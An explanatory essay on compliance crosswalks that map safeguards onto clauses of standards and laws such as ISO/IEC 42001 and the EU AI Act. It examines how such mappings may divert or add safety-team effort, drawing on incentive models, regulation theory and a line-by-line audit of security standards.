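# How mapping technical controls onto legal clauses shapes what safety teams build

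## What a crosswalk is and where safety teams meet one

A crosswalk, also called a mapping, is a table that shows which parts of one document correspond to which parts of another. In cybersecurity, privacy and AI governance, one side usually lists the requirements of a law or a standard, and the other lists the requirements of a second document or the safeguards that an organisation already runs.

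A control is a safeguard that an organisation puts in place. It may be technical, like encryption, a filter on a chatbot's output or a test before release, or procedural, like a policy or a review meeting. A clause is a single requirement in a law, code or standard. To certify that an organisation or a system meets a standard, an outside auditor goes through the standard's clauses and asks for evidence on each. A company with hundreds of controls and several auditors needs a crosswalk, which is an index to all that evidence.

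Safety engineers rarely write these tables. Typically, a colleague in compliance sends an engineer a spreadsheet row with the engineer's name in the "owner" column and asks for a test report or a screenshot. Some months later, the rows that are still empty become tickets in the team's backlog. The company is then using a record of its existing work to plan new work, which raises the question of whether people are being assigned the work that most reduces risk or the work that best fits a clause.

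### The documents in the columns

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) covers organisations that store, process or transmit payment card data. The card companies created it and enforce it through contracts with banks and merchants, so it binds firms although it is not a law. Many of its requirements are concrete, such as encrypting card numbers sent over public networks and scanning for vulnerabilities every three months.

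SOC 2 is a report, though salespeople often call it a certificate. An accountant examines the controls of a service company, such as a cloud host or a payroll provider, against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Security is always in scope, and the company decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The company also designs the controls that the accountant tests.

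ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for information security. It is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how safe a given product is. The organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls, justifies the ones it leaves out, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same design to AI. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, describes it as the first certifiable standard for an AI management system, published in December 2023, with thirty-eight controls under nine objectives in Annex A and guidance on applying them in Annex B. Certification is voluntary. Accredited bodies grant it, typically for three years with annual checks. Organisations of any size that provide or use AI can apply the standard, according to the scope text in Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). Each organisation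 has to decide which risks are unacceptable based on its context, its contracts or the law.

The EU AI Act is binding law that regulates AI systems by their intended purpose. Article 5 bans some practices. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are either safety components of products the EU already regulates or stand-alone systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and migration. Their providers must manage risks, govern their data, keep logs, arrange human oversight and meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which include large language models.

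The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary companion to that chapter, consists of commitments divided into measures. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers Commitment 8, which concerns who at a provider is responsible for managing systemic risk. Under Measure 8.1, providers allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Under Measure 8.2, they give the people with those responsibilities staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 concerns a healthy risk culture. The Commission concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it finds that measure most in need of clarification, and it provides a detailed checklist only for that one. An organisation chart with four names on it is good evidence for Measure 8.1, but it is less clear what a provider could use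 as evidence of a healthy risk culture.

### How people make a crosswalk

The fullest public account of the method is *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It begins with the complaint that many existing tables pair two items without indicating how they relate. For example, if a table pairs some standard's "Identity Governance" control with "Account Management" in NIST's own catalogue of security controls, a reader cannot tell whether the two are equivalent, whether one is a part or a precondition of the other, or whether they merely overlap. Anyone who needs to know has to read both documents, which is most of the work the table was meant to save.

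NIST's remedy adds three steps to the mapper's usual process. The mapper first writes down how the table will be used: who will read it and why, which kinds of item it pairs and at what level of detail, whether it maps from A to B, from B to A, or both, and how exhaustive it will be. NIST recommends recording only the strongest direct relationships, because a table that includes every faint connection is useless. Two clauses may therefore still be related even if a good crosswalk doesn't pair them.

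Next the mapper picks a style of relationship. NIST calls the simplest style a "concept crosswalk", using "crosswalk" more narrowly than the trade does. This style records only that two items are related. A structural mapping records only which item sits under which heading. A supportive mapping records how one item helps to achieve another, and its distinctions matter more to an engineer. A control can be an example of how to meet a clause, in which case other controls would also work. It can be integral to the clause, so that nobody can meet the clause without it. Or it can precede the clause, as a prerequisite that isn't part of it. In one NIST project, a service that signs certificates for devices is an example of a way to make credentials verifiable and revocable, but it is integral to binding a device's identity to its credential.

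The remaining style, which borrows from set theory, treats each item as a set of contents and allows five relationships between items A and B. The first four examples below simplify entries in NIST's mapping between its Cybersecurity Framework and its Privacy Framework, with one pair reversed to show the subset relationship. The fifth example is invented.

| A is… | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
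| a subset of B | B contains everything in A, and more | A: manage physical access to data and devices. B: manage and protect physical access to assets. |
| intersecting with B | They overlap, and each has content the other lacks | A: limit access to physical and logical assets and facilities. B: limit access to data and devices. |
| equal to B | Same content, perhaps in other words | A: issue, verify and revoke credentials for authorised users. B: do so for authorised individuals. |
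| a superset of B | A contains everything in B, and more | A: manage and protect physical access to assets. B: manage physical access to data and devices. |
| unrelated to B | No overlap | A: encrypt stored card numbers. B: publish an annual energy report. |

The mapper also has to state whether the comparison is based on wording (syntactic), meaning (semantic) or the result of carrying the two items out (functional). This choice can change the answer. The two texts in the "equal" row differ by a word or so, which means their wording only intersects. They are equal in meaning only if "users" and "individuals" refer to the same people in their respective documents.

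The last step is to pair controls with clauses and write down the reason for each pair. Scarfone and colleagues suggest pairing a sample first and having other experts review it, because one person's reading of a clause can easily be idiosyncratic.

An organisation should want a crosswalk to show which part of a clause a control leaves undone. Let L be everything the clause demands and C everything the control delivers. The undone part is L \ C, the contents of L that are not in C. If L is equal to C or a subset of it, nothing remains undone. If C is a proper subset of L, something remains, and a careful reader can work out what. If the two merely intersect, something remains, but the label doesn't show what. NIST runs into this problem when it converts set-theory tables into supportive ones. A program can convert "subset", "equal" and "superset" automatically, but an expert has to go back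 to the texts to convert "intersects with". Reducing any mapping to a bare list of pairs is easier, since it only requires deleting the column of relationship types.

### A row about retiring AI systems

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, sorts desirable outcomes under four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST's crosswalk pairs these outcomes with clauses and controls in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It is a two-column list that doesn't include relationship types or reasons for the pairings.

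For example, the outcome Govern 1.7 calls for procedures to decommission and phase out AI systems "safely and in a manner that does not increase risks" or make the organisation less trustworthy. The crosswalk pairs it with a single entry, B.6.2.6, "AI system operation and monitoring".

The pairing is a reasonable guide to which part of ISO/IEC 42001 to open. It puts a system's retirement where it belongs, after deployment and with the people who run the system. NIST's own framework makes the same association in outcome Manage 4.1, which includes decommissioning in the plan for monitoring systems after deployment.

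The mapping omits Govern 1.7's condition that AI systems be retired safely. For example, a hospital that replaces a model for sorting emergency patients would have to find every piece of software that still calls the old model, withdraw its access to patient records, decide what happens to its stored data and check that the new model is no worse for the patients the old one handled well. None of these tasks appears in the title of B.6.2.6, "operation and monitoring". The hospital could file a year of excellent uptime charts under B.6.2.6 and show an entry against Govern 1.7 without having planned a retirement. In NIST's later vocabulary, the relationship between the two looks like "intersects with" at best, but the crosswalk gives only the titles of the controls, so readers would have to check the standard to be sure.

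The same entry, B.6.2.6, is listed against fifteen of the framework's outcomes, including monitoring a system in production, tracking risks that are hard to measure, monitoring pre-trained models and communicating incidents. A team with one well-kept set of monitoring records therefore has something to enter in fifteen rows. But the outcome on deactivating systems that misbehave, Manage 2.4, has no link to monitoring; its four entries concern intended use, information for users, technical documentation and design processes. People make these tables by hand, and the tables contain mistakes, so they deserve about as much trust as any other long spreadsheet. One row, for example, gives control B.2.2 the title "Customers", while other rows in the same table call it "AI policy".

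### A clause with no control

More detailed notation helps only to a limited extent. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* (2026) follows NIST's set-theory style. It compares the Act line by line with a large catalogue of controls and adds a score of up to 10 for the strength of each match.

Most of the practices that Article 5 bans have a control written to match them. The entries for manipulative techniques, social scoring, inferring emotions at work and scraping faces to build recognition databases are all marked "intersects with" and scored 8. Article 5.1(h), which covers police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, is marked "No applicable SCF control" and scored 0, probably because the catalogue serves companies and the clause concerns police forces. A police force that used the table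 as its to-do list would find nothing specific to the clause that concerns it most.

In the crosswalk, the opening words of Article 5.1, which only introduce the list of bans, are a subset of a general control on ensuring that deployed AI complies with applicable law. The match scores 10, which is logically correct because practically any clause of any statute is a subset of "obey the law". But the match gives an engineer nothing to do. The score measures how completely a control covers a clause on paper, so a control can score high because it is vague.

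A team can't learn much about its gaps by counting the empty rows in a crosswalk, because some rows cover text that no company could have a control for. Examples are the articles on the Act's subject matter and scope, and the paragraph on the European Commission's annual reports.

Article 4, on AI literacy, shows how a mapping can go out of date. When the Secure Controls Framework issued this version in March 2026, the article required companies to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. The table marks this duty as "equal" to a control on defining, assessing and documenting proficiency requirements. That rating was already generous, since a company can document its requirements and still leave people undertrained. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced the duty to ensure literacy with a duty to take measures that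 support its development, so anyone still using the March table is matching controls to a superseded text.

### When the law supplies the table

That regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also moved the Act's deadlines. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and most other provisions since 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems would also have applied from that last date, but the Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. They will apply to the listed stand-alone uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028.

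The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems for which such output is foreseeable and reproducible and whose providers lack adequate safeguards. This part of the law is unusually close to engineering, and its recitals list refusal training, content classifiers and abuse detection among the possible measures. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the harm or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, so a policy document would hardly be enough.

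The EU gave a shortage of standards as one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the EU cites in its Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider who follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume the provider meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise. Each harmonised standard comes with a crosswalk, an annex that maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses. Unlike the tables from NIST or a private catalogue, this annex has legal consequences.

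Only one harmonised standard for the EU AI Act had taken effect by October 2026. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC received the Commission's request for standards in May 2023 and missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard, on quality management systems for AI providers, in July 2026. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development that month, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Developers of those models can follow the Code of Practice, which the Commission presents as a comparable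 tool, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

Neither does ISO/IEC 42001, though it is easy to think otherwise because it has also been a European standard, with "EN" in front of its name, since March 2026. The European Commission does not consider its goals and definitions aligned with the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared the two in webinar slides and found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 for three elements of the Act's Article 17: a strategy for legal compliance, the reporting of serious incidents, and communication with the authorities. A company could therefore hold the certificate and still have no procedure for telling a regulator that its system had hurt someone. BSI sells standards and was promoting the new one, so it had an interest in finding gaps, but its findings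 are consistent with the Commission's view.

### Why organisations want them anyway

A crosswalk can reduce duplicate work. Suppose a company reviews every quarter who has access to its production systems. The PCI DSS assessor, the SOC 2 accountant and the ISO/IEC 27001 auditor all want evidence of that review. Without a crosswalk, three people may collect the same evidence under three names. Dhiman describes the same pattern in AI governance, where security staff pursue ISO/IEC 42001, engineers adopt the NIST framework and lawyers read the AI Act, each with a separate inventory and risk register. With a crosswalk, the company can keep a single library of controls, enter each control once and count it toward every framework it fits.

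Dhiman favours such a library but warns that clause-by-clause tables make the three documents look interchangeable. The AI Act is a law about systems and the roles of those who supply and use them, NIST's framework is guidance on managing risk, and the third is a standard for organisations. They also treat risk differently. Under the AI Act, risk depends mostly on whether a use is on a list, while under NIST's framework, organisations continually measure risk in context.

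A library of this kind also divides a team's work into mapped work, which the team can enter against a clause as evidence of compliance, and unmapped work, which is everything else, however useful. Suppose a safety team has a free month and must choose between three projects. It could improve its monitoring records, which count towards fifteen rows of NIST's table. It could write and rehearse a procedure for retiring old models, although the row for retirement already has something in it. Or it could investigate a failure that worries its own engineers but that no clause mentions.

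## Why a mapping might redirect effort, and why it might add to it

A safety team with a free month can earn credit for some projects and not for others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled this situation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their opening example is a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which standardised exams hardly measure.

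In the model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks. The employer can't observe effort, only imperfect measures of its results, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus in proportion to those measures. If there are two tasks and the employer can measure only task 1, the best bonus rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder for the worker as they do more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder one task gets when they do more of the other. The worker's dislike of risk, r, and the noise in the measure, σ², shrink the bonus without changing its sign.

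The sign depends on the numerator. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, and the more the employer values the unmeasured task, the smaller the bonus for the measured one should be. The best bonus can be zero even for a task that the employer wants done and can measure perfectly. If one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

The most extreme case is a home-repair contractor. A homeowner can check whether the job finishes on time, but can't easily measure attention to detail or helpful advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless without some of this unmeasured care, and that the contractor finds an hour equally burdensome whichever task it goes to. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then leads the contractor to spend no time on the unmeasured care, so the homeowner should pay a fixed fee. The fixed fee works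 because they also assume that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer prefers. Most safety engineers probably do the same.

Audits work like the bonus for a safety team, because only mapped work helps it pass audits and close tickets. The analogy holds only if the team's hours are limited and mapped and unmapped work compete for them, which they don't always do. Suppose a clause requires a company to log the chatbot answers that users complain about. Setting up the logs takes time, but they let an engineer investigate a strange failure in an afternoon instead of a week. Giving the team credit for the logs would then lead it to do more unmapped work.

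Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest remedying this by putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. A company could have a compliance group that fills in the crosswalk and a research group that never sees it. This is harder to do if only two people understand the model and both groups need them.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a team splits 100 units of effort between m units of mapped work and u units of unmapped work, and this reduces risk by 4√m + 6√u. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of either kind of work reduces risk by less than the one before. The numbers are invented, and they make unmapped work more valuable than mapped work.

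A team that cares only about risk will shift effort until one more unit reduces risk equally in either place, which means 2/√m = 3/√u. The best split is about 31 units on mapped controls and 69 on unmapped ones, which reduces risk by 72.1.

Now suppose audits add a private reward of 8√m, through praise, promotions or fewer awkward meetings. The team still cares about risk, so it maximises 12√m + 6√u. It chooses 80 mapped and 20 unmapped, and risk reduction falls to 62.6.

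The legal duty behind the audits may also persuade managers to spend more. If they raise the budget to 150, the team keeps its 80:20 split and risk reduction rises to 76.7, which is higher than before the audits began. A budget of about 133 would be enough to match the pre-audit level.

| Situation | Mapped | Unmapped | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 100, no audit reward | 31 | 69 | 72.1 |
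| Budget 100, audit reward | 80 | 20 | 62.6 |
| Budget 150, audit reward | 120 | 30 | 76.7 |
| Budget 150, no audit reward | 46 | 104 | 88.3 |

Diversion is effort that a team moves from unmapped to mapped work because only mapped work earns credit. In the example, it amounts to 49 units. Added effort is the money, staff or authority that a team gains because a legal requirement exists, which in the example is the extra 50 units. Both can happen at once. At a budget of 150, the company is safer than it was at the start, but it would be safer still if its team ignored the auditors' praise.

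The result depends on the size of the reward. With a reward of 2√m instead of 8√m, a team with 100 units would split them evenly and reduce risk by 70.7. The loss would be too small for most studies to detect.

Mapped work increases whether a requirement diverts effort or adds to it, so researchers can't tell the two apart by counting new controls. They need the hours spent on mapped and unmapped work before and after the requirement, the total budget, and a comparison with similar teams that the requirement didn't cover. The requirement has diverted effort if the total budget stays flat and unmapped work shrinks, and added effort if the budget grows and unmapped work holds steady. These data are hard to get because companies keep good records only of mapped work.

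A researcher who wants to know whether the company became safer also needs a measure of risk that doesn't come from the audit. In the example with 100 units, the risk reduction from mapped work rises from 22.2 to 35.8 while the total risk reduction falls, so an auditor who looked only at mapped work would report a large improvement.

The law itself can also provide the reward through a safe harbour, a provision that spares an organisation a duty or liability if it has adopted a named control or framework. Some US states have excused hospitals from notifying patients about lost data if the data were encrypted. Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2016), in *Mandatory Standards and Organizational Information Security*, modelled a firm with two linked security controls, only one of which a standard regulates. They found that a stricter standard doesn't necessarily make the firm more secure, and that the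 link between the standard and actual security weakens further if compliance also reduces the firm's liability after a breach. In their model, when policymakers set the standard as well as they can, security is higher if the firm bears more of the damage itself.

### When the paperwork becomes the law

Real mapped work may reduce no risk at all, unlike the mapped work in the example, which always reduces some. It may be symbolic compliance, which means policies, documents or roles that signal obedience to a law but change little in practice. For instance, an employer can write an anti-discrimination policy and never enforce it, or hire a diversity officer with no power.

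The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how courts came to accept such symbols under US employment law. She called the process legal endogeneity, because the meaning of the law develops inside the organisations it is supposed to regulate. Waldman (2020) sets out her account stage by stage in *Privacy Law's False Promise* and argues that the same process is happening in privacy law.

The process starts with a vague law, such as Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination at work but doesn't define it. Personnel managers and company lawyers have to decide what the ban requires, and they tend to treat it as a lawsuit risk to reduce. They write policies, run training, set up complaints procedures and keep paper trails, and their counterparts at other companies copy them. An employee with a grievance then takes it to an office inside the company, where the people who designed the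 procedure also apply it. If the employee sues anyway, the company's lawyers cite the procedure as a defence.

Judges complete the process gradually. At first they only mention that a company has a complaints procedure. Later they treat the procedure as evidence of whether discrimination took place, and eventually some accept its existence as sufficient. The US Supreme Court encouraged this in *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986) by suggesting that a good grievance procedure could help protect an employer from liability for sexual harassment. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998) it created a formal defence for employers who take reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, if the employee unreasonably fails to use the procedures provided. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found that grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies first became symbols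 of compliance inside organisations, and that they influence what judges regard as compliance.

Edelman's account doesn't require bad faith. Waldman thinks many privacy professionals sincerely want to follow the spirit of the law, and accepts that a policy can be a first step towards changing how a company behaves. He also thinks the process is incomplete in privacy law and can still be reversed.

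AI law contains plenty of vague language. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) describes how the EU AI Act creates pressure to comply but leaves it uncertain what compliance means, so companies, auditors and other groups have to negotiate the meaning of its abstract requirements.

Europe can also reach the last stage through harmonised standards, which carry a presumption of conformity, without waiting for judges to get there gradually. Company experts sit on the committees that draft these standards, so a company's current practice can become part of a standard and gain legal force. This isn't necessarily bad, because the companies may have found the safeguards that work.

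Existing controls can shape the clauses they are later mapped to, which makes crosswalks harder to interpret. For example, suppose a laboratory has tested its models every quarter for years, in a format that suits its staff. One of its engineers then joins a standards committee, and the finished standard requires documented tests at planned intervals. The laboratory's crosswalk shows a perfect match, even though the clause didn't change what the laboratory built. A competitor that relies on continuous monitoring may now have to add periodic tests it doesn't need. To find out which way the influence ran, a researcher would have to compare the date of each control with the dates of the clause's drafts.

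### What a mapping can add

A mapping is most useful to organisations that do very little, because diverting effort is harmful only if the team was doing something better with the time. *Compliance Cautions* (2020) gives examples of what security guidelines ask for: antivirus software on every system, and background checks before an employee gets privileged access. An expert team may find such requirements tedious, but a small company that has neither would benefit from a list. In the numerical example, a team that does no mapped work reduces risk by only 60, so even the 80:20 split would be an improvement.

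Such a baseline doesn't have to limit what teams do. Waldman notes that Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed leading chief privacy officers who treated legal rules as a minimum.

Shared clauses also make companies easier to compare. A hospital choosing between two suppliers of diagnostic software can ask both for their evidence on the same requirement. Without a shared list, each supplier would present whatever it does best. The comparison still depends on the quality of the evidence, because two suppliers with identical policies may run very different systems.

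The most important argument that a mapping adds effort concerns budgets. A legal requirement shifts the burden of persuasion to whoever wants to skip a control. Without one, an engineer who wants the control has to persuade managers that the reduction in risk justifies the cost. A team that has been requesting two engineers for a year can get them when a crosswalk row is marked "no evidence", and those engineers will spend some of their time on other work.

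Companies may start hiring before a law applies. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. They urge policymakers to use the prospect of regulation to get companies to build their capacity for responsible AI work. They also want rules that put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance, since a company can easily respond to that prospect with a new policy and a new job title.

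### Rules that make companies plan

Some clauses don't name a control. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes rules by the stage at which a regulator intervenes. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or steps. Performance-based rules set a result, such as a maximum level of emissions. Management-based rules require a company to study its own hazards and make a plan for them.

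Technology-based rules suit industries where companies are similar and their technology is stable. Performance-based rules need results that a regulator can measure cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management-based rules where neither condition holds, as in food safety. No two juice factories are identical, and the results of a laboratory test for bacteria may arrive after the meat has reached the shops. Much of AI seems to fit this description. ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are similar in design to management-based rules, though no government has to enforce them.

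A planning clause can limit diversion because it lets a safety team map work that would otherwise go unmapped. If the team's engineers worry about a failure that no clause mentions, they can add it to the company's risk assessment, and their investigation then counts as evidence of compliance. A clause that names a particular control doesn't let them do this.

Whether a company acts on its plan depends on its incentives. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a company compares the cost of planning with the payoff it expects from carrying out the plan. If planning looks worthwhile and the plan turns out to be profitable, the company will do both without a law. If it wouldn't plan on its own but would profit from carrying out the plan, the law only has to require planning. Massachusetts relied on that second case when it required firms to plan reductions in toxic chemicals but not to carry the plans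 out. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. If carrying out the plan would lose the company money, the regulator has to enforce that stage too. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is that companies lack both incentives and the regulator must enforce both stages.

Enforcing only the second stage can backfire. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that a study of its hazards will reveal a way to save $1 million. It would pay up to $100,000 for the study. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a problem that the regulator will force the company to fix for $2 million. The company would then lose $100,000 on average, even before paying for the study, so it prefers not to look. An AI company could have the same reason not to run a test whose result it might have to act on.

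The early results from food safety were mixed. After the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to analyse their hazards, it found salmonella in its samples about 10 to 60% less often, depending on the product. But when it reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the hazard analysis was incomplete. Its inspectors were present at every plant, but they lacked the expertise to judge a plant's plan and could check only whether staff followed it. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year, and on about half of its visits the production line it had chosen to inspect wasn't running, so inspectors reviewed the paperwork instead.

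Coglianese and Lazer caution that such before-and-after figures don't control for other causes. Massachusetts, for example, credited its law for part of a 41% fall in toxic chemical use between 1990 and 1999. Its toxic emissions also fell, but emissions fell faster than the national average in many New England states without comparable programmes. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the main form of environmental protection.

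### Predictions

If mapping mainly redirects effort, we would expect teams with fixed budgets to cut work that isn't mapped to a clause after a requirement arrives, and to cut it most where compliance earns the most credit. We would also expect companies to adopt the controls that a law rewards and neglect substitutes it doesn't mention, and harms the clauses don't cover to become more common even as audit results improve.

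If mapping mainly adds effort, spending and staff should grow after a requirement is introduced, particularly in organisations that previously did little safety work, and work not mapped to any legal clause should hold steady or increase. Practitioners should be able to name projects they got approved because of a clause.

If compliance is symbolic, certified organisations should have more policies and job titles than uncertified ones, but no better results when outsiders test their systems. This gap between paperwork and test results should be wider where auditors accept a document as evidence than where they have to see a control work.

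If company practice is becoming law, we would expect many controls to be older than the clauses they match, and those clauses to resemble the documents of the companies that helped write the law. We would also expect regulators and courts to increasingly treat the presence of a control as proof of compliance without asking what it achieves.

Planning clauses should work better than lists of named controls when systems differ widely, but only if the auditor understands the hazards well enough to notice which ones the company has left out.

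## Line-by-line audits of security standards

Work that maps onto clauses can crowd out better work only if the clauses don't already require that better work. One way to check is to assume that an organisation follows a standard perfectly and look for what could still go wrong. Rock Stevens and colleagues did this for three American standards in *Compliance Cautions*.

The audit covered three standards: Publication 1075, the Internal Revenue Service's rules for agencies that receive federal tax information; PCI DSS, the security standard for payment card data; and CIP 007-6, a North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standard for the computer systems behind the power grid. An agency that ignores Publication 1075 risks losing access to the data but pays no fine, while a NERC violation can cost up to $1 million a day.

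### Six readers and four experts

Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in security, each read Publication 1075 line by line. They logged a "security concern" wherever following the text as written could lead to poor security. Then they compared their logs and dropped any concern that even one of them rejected. Three of them went on to read PCI DSS and four read CIP 007-6, with one person in both groups.

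They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

On all three standards, the readers scored about 0.8 for agreement on whether a control contained a concern, which means they disagreed about a fifth as often as chance would predict. That agreement is high, but the readers had trained together on shared definitions. In *How to Hack Compliance*, a companion paper on the method, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues accept that another group might have found different concerns.

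Four compliance experts then checked 49 of the concerns. Two worked for New York City's cyber defence agency and could search their own network for the problems in Publication 1075. One had long experience of assessing companies against PCI DSS, and one had helped write the NERC standards. Experts could "confirm" a concern only if they had seen it in practice, and rated it "plausible" if it could arise somewhere else.

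| | IRS 1075 | PCI DSS | NERC CIP 007-6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 309 | 851 | 79 | 1,239 |
| Security concerns | 81 | 46 | 21 | 148 |
| *Risk:* extremely high | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| high | 13 | 8 | 4 | 25 |
| moderate | 32 | 22 | 6 | 60 |
| low | 34 | 16 | 10 | 60 |
| *Cause:* data vulnerability | 37 | 7 | 1 | 45 |
| unenforceable control | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| under-defined process | 27 | 29 | 20 | 76 |
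| ambiguous specification | 14 | 10 | 0 | 24 |
| *Checked by experts* | 20 | 20 | 9 | 49 |
| confirmed | 17 | 18 | 1 | 36 |
| plausible | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| rejected | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The experts' verdicts can't be generalized to all 148 concerns, because the researchers deliberately gave the experts most of the riskiest ones. The verdicts also vary by standard. The NERC expert confirmed only one concern in nine. The researchers had read each document on its own, and the expert pointed out that other NERC documents cover some of what CIP 007-6 leaves out.

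They considered CIP 007-6 the strongest of the three standards. It has the fewest concerns, but it is also by far the shortest. It has about 27 concerns per hundred controls, compared with 26 in Publication 1075 and 5 in PCI DSS. Neither the total nor the rate is a good way to rank the standards, because controls vary in size and one control can contain several concerns.

### What the clauses leave out

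A data vulnerability is a clause that makes a breach possible if people follow it. Publication 1075 explains how to restore a system from backups after an attack, but it doesn't tell technicians to check the backups first, so they could reinstall the attacker's software along with everything else.

All three unenforceable controls are in Publication 1075. One applies the publication's physical security rules, including those on badges and guards, to people who work from home.

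Under-defined processes make up about half of the concerns. In these cases, the clause names a task but omits a step that makes the task useful. For example, Publication 1075 requires an inventory of the devices on a network but not a comparison with the devices that ought to be there, so a complete and accurate inventory could include an attacker's laptop. In the most serious example, the researchers reported finding no rule in any of the NERC documents that requires power grid operators to keep a test system for software patches. A faulty patch on a live system could cut power to a hospital.

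A specification is ambiguous if readers can interpret it in different ways, some of them unsafe. For example, PCI DSS required companies to fix the weaknesses found in a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, but it set no deadline and didn't assign responsibility for the repairs. One PCI assessor said that companies often put off these repairs, then assign one or two people to them full time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection.

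A crosswalk would show none of these problems. NIST's set notation describes how a control relates to a clause, so it can show which part of the clause the control doesn't meet, but not whether the clause covers the whole risk. For example, the device inventory would be marked "equal" to its clause.

Some clauses seem to make security worse. Publication 1075 required staff to change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down near their desks. The researchers thought agencies might have made a better choice without the rule. Under two PCI DSS provisions, assessors had to examine wireless scanning and automated monitoring only if a company used them, so a manager worried about failing the assessment might prefer not to install them. The researchers rated this risk as low and inferred the incentive from the text, not from observing managers.

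The NERC expert said that NERC fined companies even for weaknesses they found and reported themselves, and believed this discouraged them from taking extra precautions that might uncover more. This resembles Coglianese and Lazer's case of the company that prefers not to study its own hazards.

### Is a literal reading fair?

A reader who takes every sentence literally will find gaps in almost any document. NIST told the researchers that compliance programmes were not meant to be audit checklists, but all four experts had seen auditors use them that way. Three IRS auditors who visited the New York network in early 2018 went through Publication 1075 line by line.

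The literal reading therefore describes many audits fairly well, but it is less accurate about what organisations do between them. The New York experts rejected two concerns because their agency already went beyond the text by encrypting whole tax records and gathering background checks from everywhere a person had lived or worked. Although Publication 1075 didn't require either, the agency also had a board that reviewed every change to its systems and a tool that raised an alert whenever a new device joined the network, which dealt with the inventory problem.

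The same agency's compliance team and several technicians had spent about four months preparing for the 2018 audit. This heavy load of work mapped to the standard didn't stop the agency from doing useful work outside it, though it might have done more with those four months. The NERC expert had seen some facilities steadily replace obsolete equipment and others do exactly what the standard required.

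The audit gives good evidence of a gap between clauses and risk. It can't show that anyone neglected better work because of a clause, since the researchers assumed compliance and didn't track how teams used their time. Breaches at certified companies, such as the retailer Target's in 2013, two months after its audit, don't show this either. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) later examined the measures that organisations add on their own.

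### Shrinking the audited area

An organisation can also make an audit easier by giving the auditor less to look at. *Compliance Cautions* cites a 2017 article about organisations that rearranged their teams and networks so that fewer systems fell under federal requirements.

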